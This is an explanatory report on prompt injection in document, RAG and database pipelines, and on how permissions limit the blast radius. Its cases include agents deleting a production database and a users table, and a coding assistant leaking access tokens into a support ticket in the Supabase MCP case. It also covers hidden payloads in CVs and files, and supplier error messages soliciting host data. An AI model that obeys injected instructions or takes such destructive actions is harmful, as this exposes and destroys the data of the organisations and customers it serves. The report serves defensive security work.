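# Prompt injection in document and dataset pipelines: how far one payload can reach, and how permissions and architecture limit it

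## What prompt injection is and what "blast radius" measures

Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is an attack on software that uses a language model. The attacker writes text, the software passes it to the model along with the rest of its input, and the model follows the attacker's words as if they came from the developer or the user. The usual result is a bad answer if the model only writes text for a person to read. A model that can also query a database, open files or send email can carry out the attacker's instructions with whatever permissions the software has.

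Software that processes documents in bulk is especially exposed to prompt injection because outsiders write many of the documents. Anyone who can submit a support ticket, an invoice or a job application can put instructions in it. The harm depends on how likely the model is to follow the instructions and on the *blast radius*, security engineers' term for how much data the model can reach and how many actions it can take.

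### Agents, tools and pipelines

An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as database queries, file reads or email, to carry out a task. The model only produces text. An ordinary program gives it a list of available tools, and the model writes a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The program runs the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there until the task is done. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as keeping an internal state, taking in inputs and tool results, forming intentions, and issuing actions that the host system permits or denies. Its survey of the research found that existing defences concentrate on the earlier stages, where the agent takes in content and forms intentions, and neglect the last one, where other software can still refuse an action the model has proposed.

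Documents usually reach an agent through a pipeline, the sequence of steps that takes in, parses, stores, retrieves and analyses documents or dataset rows. A worker is the process or machine that runs one of those steps. The requester is the person the agent is working for. Someone using a chat assistant is at the keyboard and may notice something odd, but the requester for a nightly batch job may be a manager who set it up months ago and sees only its final output.

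### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Databases have a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers solved it with the parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the user's input so that the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never have an equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from a single sequence of tokens. That sequence contains both the developer's instructions and the document's contents, and the prediction mechanism does not treat them as separate categories.

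Current models receive text under role tags that mark it as coming from the system's developer, the user, the model's own reasoning or a tool, and they are trained to treat tool output as information rather than as commands. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models rely on these tags to identify the role of a text. It trained simple classifiers to estimate, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to each token. The training passages were identical apart from their tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of a tag. The researchers then put an entire short conversation about gardening under the user tag. In the open model gpt-oss-20b, the style of the text outweighed the tag, and passages that read like the model's own reasoning still registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% and as user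 text with only 2%.

This finding gives a fairly concrete account of how an injection works, in which the model gives text in a document the authority of whatever role the text resembles. The method needs access to a model's internals, so extending the finding to closed commercial models is a reasonable inference rather than a direct result. Training can make models obey injected text less often, but it has not produced a boundary like the one in a parameterised query, which stops input from being run as a command however it is worded.

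Shi and colleagues add an argument from computability theory. No general procedure can examine an arbitrary agent and decide whether it will stay within a set of permissions on every possible input. Such a procedure would solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved undecidable. The result covers arbitrary agents, so someone may still prove useful things about a particular restricted one. It also concerns predicting what an agent will attempt, so a program can still refuse a forbidden call when the call arrives.

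### Direct and indirect injection

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection. In direct injection, the attacker supplies hostile text to the model, for example by typing it into a chat window. In indirect injection, the attacker places instructions in content that an agent later reads as data, such as a web page, an email, a retrieved record or a tool response. The injected instructions are the payload. David C's example is a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a line of text in their CV telling the model to approve the application.

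A direct attacker is already a user, trying to get past the operator's rules to reach a restricted tool or another customer's data. An indirect attacker may have no rights in the system at all. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent has permission to read the attacker's content but not to take instructions from it, and that when it follows them anyway, the resulting action carries the agent's standing rights. The indirect route is the main concern in document pipelines because they are built to read text from strangers.

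Besides triggering a forbidden call, a successful payload can change which tool the model picks, alter the arguments of a call the model would have made anyway, or change how the model interprets results it has already received. The last two are hard to spot in a log because the sequence of tool names looks normal.

### Identity, permission and two old design rules

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines terms still used to describe how to limit such damage. A principal is the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore the unit of accountability. A permission is a particular form of allowed access, such as reading or writing. To authenticate is to verify who is making a request, and to authorize is to grant a principal access to certain information. In agents, authentication can easily succeed for a request that should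 not be authorized, because a valid login shows which program sent the request but not whether the request suits the task.

Agents usually run under a service identity, an account that belongs to a program rather than a person. Companies have used such accounts for decades, often with broad permissions. A conventional program does only what its code tells it to do, so most of those permissions go unused. An agent chooses its actions at run time based on the text it reads, so it can end up using any permission the account has. Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent with permission to read email, which it can use to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links, depending on the incoming text.

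Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper also set out eight design principles, two of which recur often in work on agents. Least privilege means giving a program only the rights its current task needs, for only as long as it needs them. According to the paper, this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a right. Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. The paper advised skepticism about systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. An agent takes this shortcut when it receives a broad login at the start of a session and uses it for hours.

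*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, applies both rules to agents by treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. The checks then have to sit in a policy enforcement point, which is code outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call. A line in the prompt forbidding an action does not qualify. Jarmak (2026) observes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that such a warning changes the instructions to a process but not its capabilities.

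The two rules depend on each other, because a checkpoint achieves little if its policy lets the service identity read everything or if some calls bypass it. Least privilege is also harder to apply to agents than it was to the programs of 1975. The maker of a phone app knows what the app does and can list the permissions it needs, whereas an agent receives its task in ordinary language and may turn out to need another file halfway through. Access can also be restricted too much. Jarmak cites one practitioner's account of a year of internal deployments, in which agents that could see too little made poor decisions from partial information. Jarmak proposes setting read and write access separately, so that an agent can read a good deal but change very little.

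### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program led into using its legitimate rights for someone who lacks them. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The staff had given a compiler the right to write files in its own system directory, where it collected usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had the right to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

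Every component had worked as designed. Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found problems with each. The compiler could not refuse all files in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It could not check for the billing file by name, because the directory held other sensitive files and would acquire more. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources", the user's and its own, with no way to specify which it was using for a given write. Hardy favoured using capabilities, unforgeable references that each identify a file and carry the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and knowing the billing file's name would not give it the right to write there.

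Databases still offer the same choice. A stored function can run with the permissions of whoever created it (owner's rights) or whoever calls it (caller's rights). A function with owner's rights can do useful work that its callers don't have permission to do themselves, so it can become a confused deputy.

An agent is in a worse position than the compiler because it holds the rights of a service identity, works on a requester's behalf and reads text from strangers, all in one context. Surapani and colleagues list three differences from the classical case: the agent's choice of action is probabilistic and depends on its prompt, the chain of authority runs through several people and programs, and the hostile request arrives inside a document rather than as an explicit command. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and concludes that designers can reduce the likelihood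 and impact of attacks but should not expect to eliminate them.

That conclusion is persuasive about the model, but it doesn't rule out applying Hardy's remedy to the system around it. If the surrounding program gives the agent a reference to one file instead of a login to the whole store, no wording in a document can turn that reference into access to a second file. The model can still misuse the one file. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies this approach from end to end.

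### Blast radius

The blast radius of a compromised step is the data and effects it can reach without a new authorization decision. This definition follows Jarmak, who derives the radius from everything the running process can use: credentials, file permissions, network routes, tools, tokens other services have issued to it, and services that will act on its behalf. Shi and colleagues model permissions as a graph and define the blast radius similarly, as the set of all resources a given subject can reach.

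Jarmak's example involves no attacker. In spring 2026 a practitioner reported that an agent had deleted a production database in nine seconds, and that the backups could not be recovered because the same credentials opened both. The account is self-reported, and Jarmak notes that the public version does not reconstruct the instructions that reached the agent. The flaw in permissions is still clear, because the shared credentials made the database and its backups a single store for measuring damage, even if the architecture diagram showed two.

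The blast radius ends where a control makes a "new authorization decision", meaning that it evaluates the specific request, for instance by checking whether this requester may see this record for this task. A database that checks the service identity on every query does not limit the radius if that identity has standing rights to every table, because the check will always pass.

Measuring a blast radius means assuming the worst about the language model. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) makes this assumption in its formal model of attacks, where the language model may follow instructions in any content it has read and may use everything in the agent's memory, including secrets, to carry them out. Data that a payload could fetch through a tool counts as data the agent already holds. Many real injections will do less, but a designer who counts on that is again relying on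 the language model to resist them.

### Who granted authority, and where content can flow

Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two graphs separate. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to them, for example from a company to a service identity, then to an agent and its sub-agents. In a well-designed system, each handover narrows the authority. The provenance graph records where content came from and where it can go, for example from a stranger's email into a mailbox, then into the model's context, then into a report. A provenance label is a tag that stays with a piece of data and records its source and who may receive it.

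A mailbox appears in the delegation graph as a resource that the agent has permission to open, and in the provenance graph as a source of text by people whom nobody has authorized to direct the agent. An access-control list covers only the first relationship, so an injection can succeed without breaking any access rule. Surapani and colleagues want the system to check each tool call against both graphs, to determine what authority is available and whether the content behind the request was entitled to invoke it.

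Data can be exposed in two ways, which the graphs help to tell apart. In the first, the agent's identity can read data that its task or requester should not see. Even with no outsider involved, a payload or a mistake could put another department's salaries in a summary for a manager who has no right to them. This fault is in the delegation graph, and narrower permissions correct it. In the second, the agent reads data it is entitled to read, but the data then goes to someone who is not entitled to it. *GreyZone* (2026) describes a collaboration agent that may read private information to help an authorized user but must not disclose it to another participant. This fault is in the provenance graph, and narrower permissions only reduce how much can be disclosed. Preventing the disclosure requires control over egress, meaning any channel by which data can leave the system.

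Broad permissions and open egress channels often occur together. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents that handle data, describes how one compromised step gives access far beyond the request when an agent has broader permissions than any single task requires. If an egress channel is also open, everything within that access could be disclosed.

An agent with a small blast radius can still be untrustworthy, because an injection can corrupt its advice. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a seller who controls only their own product's description. Instructions in that description led assistants to promote the product using information they legitimately had about the user. Simulated users then chose the product more often, even though the seller gained no permissions and received no private data. Counting the records an agent can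 reach will not detect this kind of injection.

### A worked example

Suppose a software company's agent reads 10,000 support tickets every night, sorts them by urgency and writes a summary for a team leader, who is the requester. The agent runs under a service identity that an engineer created two years earlier for several jobs. That identity can also read 200,000 customer records and 40 stored access tokens, which are strings that let a program log in to other systems. The team leader's account can open only 500 tickets and the records of 500 customers.

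An attacker submits a ticket containing a payload through the public web form, which saves it to the ticket table. That night the agent reads the ticket along with the others, and the model follows the payload. What the model can read depends on the permissions the company has set.

| What the agent may read | Tickets | Customer records | Access tokens | Total items |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Everything the service identity can read | 10,000 | 200,000 | 40 | 210,040 |
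| What the requester can read | 500 | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| The ticket in hand and its customer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Limiting the agent to the requester's rights cuts its reach by a factor of 210 and removes all access to the tokens. Row-level security can impose this limit through database rules that decide which rows each identity may read or change. Limiting the agent further, to the current ticket and the record of the customer who filed it, leaves only those two items within reach. An attacker who filed the ticket from an ordinary customer account would then have little to steal, because both items are their own.

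In the narrowest setting, the agent sees one ticket at a time, so it cannot detect that thirty customers are reporting the same fault or rank tickets against each other. The company would need a separate step for those tasks, perhaps one that receives only each ticket's category and urgency score, not its text.

Counting items is also a crude measure. A token may matter more than all the customer records combined because it gives access to another system with its own contents, so 210,040 is best treated as a lower bound. The count also leaves out anything the agent can change or send. At 1,000 items, only records the team leader may legitimately see remain, which removes excess access but doesn't stop those records from going to an outsider.

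### The chance that at least one payload succeeds

The table describes the damage if an injection works. Let p be the chance that a single hostile ticket succeeds, and let k be the number of hostile tickets the agent reads. One ticket fails with probability 1 − p. If the tickets succeed or fail independently of each other, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

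1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1% and k at 100, this comes to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker who can file 100 tickets is therefore more likely than not to beat a defence that stops 99 attacks in every 100, and filing tickets takes almost no money or effort. Surapani and colleagues argue that a residual rate of a few percent may be acceptable when the concern is text quality, but not for irreversible actions, because the attacker can try again.

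The independence assumption is doubtful, and it can make the estimate too high or too low. If the attacker files 100 tickets containing the same payload, they will tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the attacker has found wording that works on this model one time in ten, and a 90% chance that the wording never works. Each ticket still succeeds 1% of the time on average, but the chance of at least one success drops from 63% to about 10%.

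Variety among the payloads, by contrast, raises the chance that at least one succeeds. Success rates in tests by Ye and colleagues ran from 2% to 70%, depending on how strongly the model mistook the injected text for a user's. If one ticket in the hundred has a 70% chance and the others about 0.3% each, the average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success rises from 63% to about 78%. David C also expects attackers to refine an attack over repeated attempts, which would raise p as k grows, and recommends watching for failed tool calls as an early sign. The 63% figure therefore illustrates how small rates accumulate, but it is not a forecast for a real system.

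Filters and model training lower p, while permissions limit how many items a successful injection can reach. Suppose a better filter cuts p tenfold, to 0.1%. The chance of at least one success among 100 hostile tickets falls from 63% to about 10%, but one success still puts all 210,040 items within reach. The attacker can also restore the old odds by filing 1,000 tickets instead of 100. Limiting the agent to the requester's rights, without the better filter, leaves the chance at 63% but cuts the reach to 1,000 items, however many tickets the attacker files.

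Multiplying chance by reach combines the two measures into an expected exposure, on the pessimistic assumption that a success exposes everything the agent can read. The original arrangement has an expected exposure of about 133,000 items. The better filter alone reduces that to about 20,000, and the requester's limit alone reduces it to about 630. When the agent handles one ticket at a time, each success exposes a different pair of items. At a 1% success rate, a hundred tickets yield one success on average, which exposes two items. The maximum is 200 items, if every payload works.

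These figures depend on the invented numbers. A company whose service identity was already narrow would gain much less from narrowing it further. The reach is also easier to determine than p. An administrator can count it from permission records before any attack, provided the records are complete and someone repeats the count whenever the agent gains a new tool. An estimate of p depends on which attacks testers thought to try, and the next attacker may write a better one.

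## How untrusted text moves through a document or dataset pipeline

A support ticket like the one in the worked example passes through several programs before a model reads it, and the model's output then passes through several more. Each program changes the form of the text and can lose the record of who wrote it. A payload's possible effects depend on where in this sequence a model reads it and what the next program does with the model's output.

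### Intake and parsing

Intake collects files, form submissions, emails or rows from another organisation's dataset. A parser then turns each item into plain text. That text may come from anyone who can submit an item or whose words the item quotes or attaches. A conventional parser contains no model, so a payload passes through it. Some pipelines use a model at this step to read scanned pages or extract fields such as a name and an amount. A payload that hijacks this model call can alter the text that every later step receives.

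Parsers and people can read different things in the same file. A Word document can contain hidden text and image descriptions, neither of which appears in the normal view. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes a compliance report with false claims in both places, one of them about a security certification. Two text extractors, markitdown and python-docx, output the hidden certification claim as an ordinary part of the report. The extractors are working correctly, since the text is in the file, but someone who checks the document in Word may not see everything the model will receive.

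Extraction can also leave text out. The same paper found that extractors for Word files drop headers, footers, footnotes, text boxes and tracked insertions. If a critical condition is in a footer, a human reviewer can see it, but it never reaches the model. An attacker can exploit this without adding instructions or false statements, so a scanner that looks for suspicious text won't detect the attack.

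PDFs have the same problem. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) examines how PDF structures, and the fallback methods that software allows, can give a model text that differs from the page a user inspected. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) cites earlier work on fonts that display one character while the file stores another, and on academic peer review, where hidden text changed the scores and written feedback that models produced. Extracting text from an image of each page would bring the model's text closer to what the reader sees, but it would not remove a visible payload, which nobody is likely to notice among 10,000 tickets.

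### Splitting, indexing and retrieval

Pipelines that answer questions from a large collection split the parsed text into passages and build a search index over them. The index may match words or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings. When a user asks a question, the software retrieves the best-matching passages and puts them in the model's prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The test pipeline in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) cuts documents into passages of fixed size, indexes them by both words and embeddings, and retrieves the top three, five or ten.

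Splitting a document into passages can separate a payload from the text that shows where it came from. For example, a heading that labels the text below it as public comments may end up in a different passage from the comments. Retrieval can then place passages by employees and by strangers side by side in one prompt. If a payload in one of them hijacks the model call, it can alter the answer and any tool calls that follow from it.

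According to *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026), for an attack to succeed, the planted text must work wherever the splitter cuts it, match the user's question and survive reranking, in which a second model rescores the candidate passages. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) found that one optimised text could consistently take over a system's behaviour once the search had returned it. Its tests included tool misuse and code execution.

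Retrieval makes an attack harder but is a poor safeguard, because a search engine ranks passages by relevance and an outsider can write a relevant one. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that one document can affect every user whose question retrieves it, possibly long after the attacker submitted it as a product review or support ticket. A filter that inspects only the user's question misses the payload because it is in the retrieved document.

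A job that processes a whole dataset does not have even this obstacle. The nightly ticket job reads every ticket, so a payload on any subject reaches the model.

### Model calls on each row

Several databases now offer language models as SQL functions, so an analyst can run a model over a column of text with one query, without exporting the data. In Snowflake, a data warehouse, AI_COMPLETE returns free-form text, AI_CLASSIFY returns a category from a list the analyst supplies, and AI_FILTER returns true or false. Snowflake's documentation recommends these functions for processing large numbers of inputs, such as the text in a large table.

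*Cortex AISQL* (Liskowski, Han and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the company's engineers, defines AI_COMPLETE as a function that takes n rows and returns n results, each computed from its own row. In the ticket example, the prompt for each call would join the analyst's instruction to one customer's message, which a stranger may have written, and the output would be one cell in a new column.

Each row has its own call, so a payload in one ticket can alter only that ticket's result. With AI_COMPLETE, the altered result can be a false summary, a link or a copy of the payload. With AI_CLASSIFY, the payload can cause a wrong category but cannot add any words. A wrong answer may still do harm. If AI_FILTER wrongly excludes a row, the rest of the query runs without it, so a fraudulent claim could be left off the list that goes to investigators.

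### Several rows in one call

Liskowski and colleagues note that a single filter on a million-row table could make a million model calls, each repeating the same instructions. Because this is expensive, other systems put several rows in each call. Yasser, Dorbani and Mhedhbi (2026), in *Factorized and Vectorized Execution*, report that current systems typically write the rows as a table in a text format such as Markdown or JSON and send it with one shared set of instructions. The model then reads one customer's words alongside another's, and the boundary between rows is no firmer than the one between instructions and data.

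*Efficient but Vulnerable* (Yue and Yao, 2025) measured how much one question in a batch can affect the answers to the others. Each call contained five questions, one of which included an instruction aimed at all the answers. Some instructions were meant to add unwanted material, such as a phishing link, and others to change the answers themselves. Across 8,000 batches of mathematics and reading questions, the average attack success rate was 92.5% for GPT-4o and 69.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the instruction targeted the reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy in mathematics fell from 92.0% to 24.6%.

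Doubling the batch to ten questions made almost no difference for the larger models. Telling the model to treat each question independently cut the attack's success rate to under 2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but did little for small open models. A classifier that read the model's internal activity detected attacked batches with about 95% accuracy. These models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but text in one row can affect the answers for other rows whenever they share a call.

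The size of the batch determines how many other people's results a payload can touch. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 tickets are hostile and the software assigns tickets to calls at random. With b tickets per call, the chance that an innocent ticket shares its call with at least one hostile ticket is approximately

1 − 0.99^(b − 1)

This is zero when b is 1. At ten tickets per call it is 8.6%, or about 860 of the 9,900 innocent tickets, and at 50 per call it is 39%, or about 3,850. A payload could reach these tickets, but how many results change depends on the model.

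An analyst may not know how many rows share a model call, because the database can decide this while planning the query. Liskowski and colleagues describe an example involving joins, which match rows from two tables. Matching 1,000 sales transcripts against 50 products pair by pair takes 50,000 calls. Snowflake's engine can rewrite some of these joins as classification, where the model chooses among several products at once, so the number of calls grows only in proportion to the number of rows. The rewrite made queries 15 to 70 times faster and often more accurate. If outside suppliers wrote the product names, the rewrite would also put competing suppliers' text in the same prompt, even though the analyst's query had not changed.

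### Summaries over many rows

A summary has to combine rows, so separate calls for each row are not enough to produce one. Snowflake's AI_AGG takes a column of text and an analyst's instruction, such as finding the three most common complaints, and returns a single text. A column often holds more than a model can read at once, so the function works in three phases. First, it collects rows into batches up to a size limit, and the model extracts the key information from each batch as notes. Further calls then combine the notes from different batches, repeatedly if necessary, until one set remains. Finally, one more call turns that set into the summary.

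Suppose the 10,000 tickets fill 20 batches of 500. A payload in one ticket shares its first call with 499 other tickets, and could make the model leave those customers' complaints out of the notes. If the notes repeat the payload, it reaches a call that also contains notes from other batches, where it could shape the whole summary. The model may instead discard the payload, because the combining phase is supposed to remove extraneous material, but that protection would be a side effect of a design for handling long columns.

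An altered summary is also harder to check than an altered row. A reviewer can compare a ticket's category with the ticket, but a paragraph about 10,000 tickets does not show which of them influenced it. Grouping helps somewhat, because if the query asks for a separate summary for each product, a hostile review of one product stays out of the calls for the others.

### Writing results back

Most pipelines save the model's output as a new column, a note on a customer's record, a report or an entry in a search index. The database usually records the pipeline's service identity as the author, so text from an outsider can later be read as the company's own data. A hijacked model call can alter whatever the pipeline saves from it, and if the saving step has permission to overwrite source records, those may change too.

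In stored injection, saved text changes what a later job does. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, Park's report for the security company Trend Micro, gives a proof of concept with a purpose-built agent and a sample database. The agent answers a question in four steps: a model classifies the question, a model writes a database query, the database runs it, and a model summarises the rows returned. In Park's scenario, an attacker saves a payload in a customer's record, using a field that customers fill in, such as feedback or delivery instructions. When a customer service representative later asks for that customer's purchase record, the payload returns with it, enters the summary prompt and makes the model send colleagues a phishing email instead of summarising the record.

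The representative's question was harmless and the database query was correct, so checking either would not have revealed the attack. Park also describes a cache that stores answers by the similarity of their titles. A malicious entry stays in the cache, which returns it to any user who asks about something similar enough, so it can affect many people over time.

A payload can also survive in the model's output. Suppose Monday's job reads a hostile ticket and writes a summary that repeats the payload. That job has no email tool, so nothing happens. On Friday, another job reads the week's summaries and emails a report to managers. The second job never opens the ticket, and its designer may regard the summaries as internal text. Deleting the ticket on Wednesday would not help, because the summary is a separate record. To clean up, someone has to find everything the pipeline derived from the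 ticket.

If a column accepts only fixed categories and ordinary code rejects any other value, untrusted text can't pass through it to later steps. The column can still pass on a wrong category.

### From labels to data agents

When a step only returns a label, ordinary code decides the next action. A data agent instead writes and runs its own queries and short programs until it can answer a question, such as why sales fell in one region. Text in a database cell can influence each of those queries and programs.

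*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) describes a merchant who plants an instruction in a product description. An agent asked to summarise the products reads the description and deletes a table of users. A classification function reading the same description could, at worst, misclassify the product. The paper treats prompt injection as a data-flow problem, in which query results become part of a prompt, and proposes a rule to keep unsanitised data out of prompts. That rule is hard to apply to an agent that must interpret free text. It suits numerical work better because, as *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests, the model can write the analysis code without reading the rows.

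### Tests on six data agents

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) broadly tested data agents in *Data Agents Under Attack*. They considered an outsider who contributes data and an insider who can question the agent. Neither attacker can change the model, the agent's code, its policies or the database software. The researchers identified eight weaknesses and developed 14 attack techniques from them. These techniques aim to make the agent do something unauthorised (hijacking), report a wrong result (misleading), or waste computing time or tokens (draining).

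For each technique, the team wrote five templates and fitted each to five business databases, which gave 25 payloads per technique and 350 in all. They fixed the payloads before running any tests. Of the six systems tested, four were open source: DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA. The other two were commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and the conversational agent in Google's BigQuery, which the team tested in May 2026. Including some repeat runs on other models, the team ran 3,075 tests.

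A hijack counted as successful if it had any unauthorised effect. An attack meant to mislead succeeded if the reported figure came within 10% of the attacker's target, and one meant to drain resources succeeded if it used about five times as much as a normal run. Seven of the 14 techniques depend on planted content, and their success rates varied widely.

| What the planted content does | Databricks | BigQuery | Four open-source agents |
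|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Becomes part of a database query | 0% | 24% | 0–48% |
| Becomes part of a program or system command | 0% | not tested | 16–68% |
| Makes a false claim about access rights | 0% | 0% | 24–56% |
| Puts a false fact or rule in a data field | 24% | 8% | 0–40% |
| Enters shared data through a converted upload | 44% | not tested | 8–76% |
| Puts a false rule in a document that contradicts the database | 80% | 84% | 0–100% |
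| Imitates a newer or more detailed policy document | 80% | 88% | 8–68% |

The commercial services resisted hijacking much better than they resisted misleading documents. Databricks often refused a hijack and cited the policy it had to follow. There is less for the agent to refuse in a misleading document. In one of the paper's examples, the agent reads a column description with an instruction to use revenue as stored, and a planted file with an instruction to scale it up. Without a rule about which source takes precedence, the agent may follow the file. Narrower permissions would not prevent this, because the agent needs no extra access to report a wrong number.

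The other seven techniques start from a user's requests, so they are not indirect injection. In one, an insider subtracts one permitted total from another to recover a single taxpayer's figure. In another, requests that lead to computationally heavy queries made LAMBDA's runs 46 times longer on average, and eight runs exceeded the 30-minute limit.

Wang and colleagues also graded how far each hijack's effects spread, using a scale they call "blast radius" that does not count the data within reach. Between 59% and 77% of the hijacking attempts on the open-source agents had no effect. On DB-GPT, which runs generated code in an isolated container, 11.3% of attempts affected the container and none got beyond it. On the other three agents, between 2.7% and 9.3% reached the host machine, the network or files outside the agent's workspace.

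The percentages in the table are rough because each is based on only 25 payloads, variations on five templates, so a single success adds four percentage points. DataInterpreter scored low mostly because it often failed to connect to the database. For BigQuery, the team supplied the hostile documents as plain text, bypassing the service's extraction step. The BigQuery figures therefore show how the agent responds to a misleading document it has received, not how often such a document would get through extraction.

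The team also ran DB-GPT with four models and concluded that changing the model redistributes the risk without removing it. No model blocked all 14 techniques, but the average attack success rate differed more than this conclusion suggests, from 36% with DeepSeek-V3.2 to between 16% and 19% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. However, planted text became part of a query about twice as often with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 as with DeepSeek-V3.2.

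### Instructions from an established supplier

Agents also read replies from the services they call, including error messages. In December 2026, The Hacker News reported in *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* that the company had sent instructions to AI agents in such messages. A developer's agent had been running routine queries through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool for about an hour when calls to several services began to fail, and some returned a long block of English text addressed to the agent.

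The text contained a request for the computer's login name and public IP address, the developer's email address from the Git version-control program, and the address of the project's code repository. The request also covered the agent's model, task, operating instructions and available tools. The queries needed none of this. An agent running with the developer's access could have found much of it on the local machine or in its own context, where restrictions on the cloud account would not apply. The prompt included a reply address. The developer sent nothing, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any data.

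The developer repeated the requests with a separate program and found a valid security certificate for the provider's own domain, which suggests the instructions came from the service itself rather than a tampered copy of the tool. A certificate confirms only where a message came from, so a pipeline that follows instructions from any authenticated supplier would have followed these.

On 2 December the company described the messages as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse. It said that frequent calls through an agent had triggered them and that it would use the information only for security. It promised to stop returning such material as prompts and to take countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use. Its explanation does not fully match the developer's tests, in which a single request triggered the messages if it carried the tool's exact identifying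 string. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. Alibaba Cloud's *AI Mode* page describes an optional setting in the tool that marks requests as coming from an agent, but this does not show that the setting triggered the prompts.

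## When the agent can read more than the person asking

In the ticket example, the agent's service identity could read far more than the team leader who wanted the summary. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, such as when many users share one account, a function runs with its owner's rights, an agent signs in to other services as the person who built it, or a search index holds copies of documents without their access rules.

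Each of these arrangements includes an access check that usually works as designed. But the check applies to an identity other than the requester's, so it can allow access to data the requester has no right to see.

### One account for every user

An agent that reads company mail or files can ask each user to sign in and then act with that user's rights, or it can serve everyone through its own service identity. The service identity is more convenient. According to Microsoft's guide to connections in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, each new user of a shared agent may see a prompt to connect because they haven't yet given consent. One remedy in the guide is to call Microsoft Graph, the company's interface to mail, files and directory data, with the application's own credentials, which needs no consent from users. Microsoft recommends this for organisation-wide calls, and individual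 sign-in for data specific to one user.

When every query comes from one account, the database cannot identify the user who made the request unless the application passes that information along. Suppose a payroll manager and an intern ask the same agent about salaries. The database checks the agent's account each time and returns the same rows. Row-level security doesn't help, because its rules have only that account to check. A developer can make the agent's software add a filter for each user, but then the protection depends on the application, and any query without the filter can return anything the account can read.

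### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase, which provides databases for application developers, publishes a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to outside services. The server lets a coding assistant query a developer's database. In 2025, researchers at the company General Analysis showed how a support ticket could exploit that connection. The software company Pomerium describes the three database roles in the demonstration.

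| Who | Role | What the role allows |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | anon | Creating their own ticket and messages |
| Human support agent | support | Reading and answering tickets, with no access to sensitive tables |
| Developer and coding assistant | service_role | Any query on any table |

Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* describes a scenario in which the attacker is a customer who files a ticket containing a payload. A developer later asks the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest tickets. The model follows the payload, reads a private table of access tokens for other services, and adds the contents to the attacker's ticket as a new message, which the attacker can read by opening the ticket.

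The database checked the assistant's role on each query. That role, service_role, can read and write every table and is exempt from row-level security by design, so every check passed. No check tested whether the assistant needed the token table to list support tickets. The assistant therefore went from a stranger's ticket to the company's tokens without a new authorization decision.

Limiting the assistant to its requester's rights would not have helped here, because the developer used the same powerful key. The human support agent is a better comparison, because that person reads tickets under a role that cannot open the token table. This suggests that the assistant could also have listed tickets without access to that table. Instead, it had a database administrator's rights.

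Supabase replied in September 2025 with *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*. It stated that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP and that row-level security remained "fully enforced", but acknowledged that the MCP server had operated at a higher privilege in this case. General Analysis, by contrast, had written that the assistant's role bypasses all row-level security.

Both descriptions are accurate, because the row-level rules still applied to the customer and the human support agent but not to the assistant's role. The difference matters mainly when repairing such a system. Rewriting the rules would not affect an exempt role, so the repair has to start with the role.

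Supabase mainly advised keeping agents away from production data (the live records of real customers) and connecting them to development copies or anonymised data instead. The company conceded that many people who build software with AI assistants have no separate development database. It had tried warnings around query results and classifiers for dangerous content, and found that these reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

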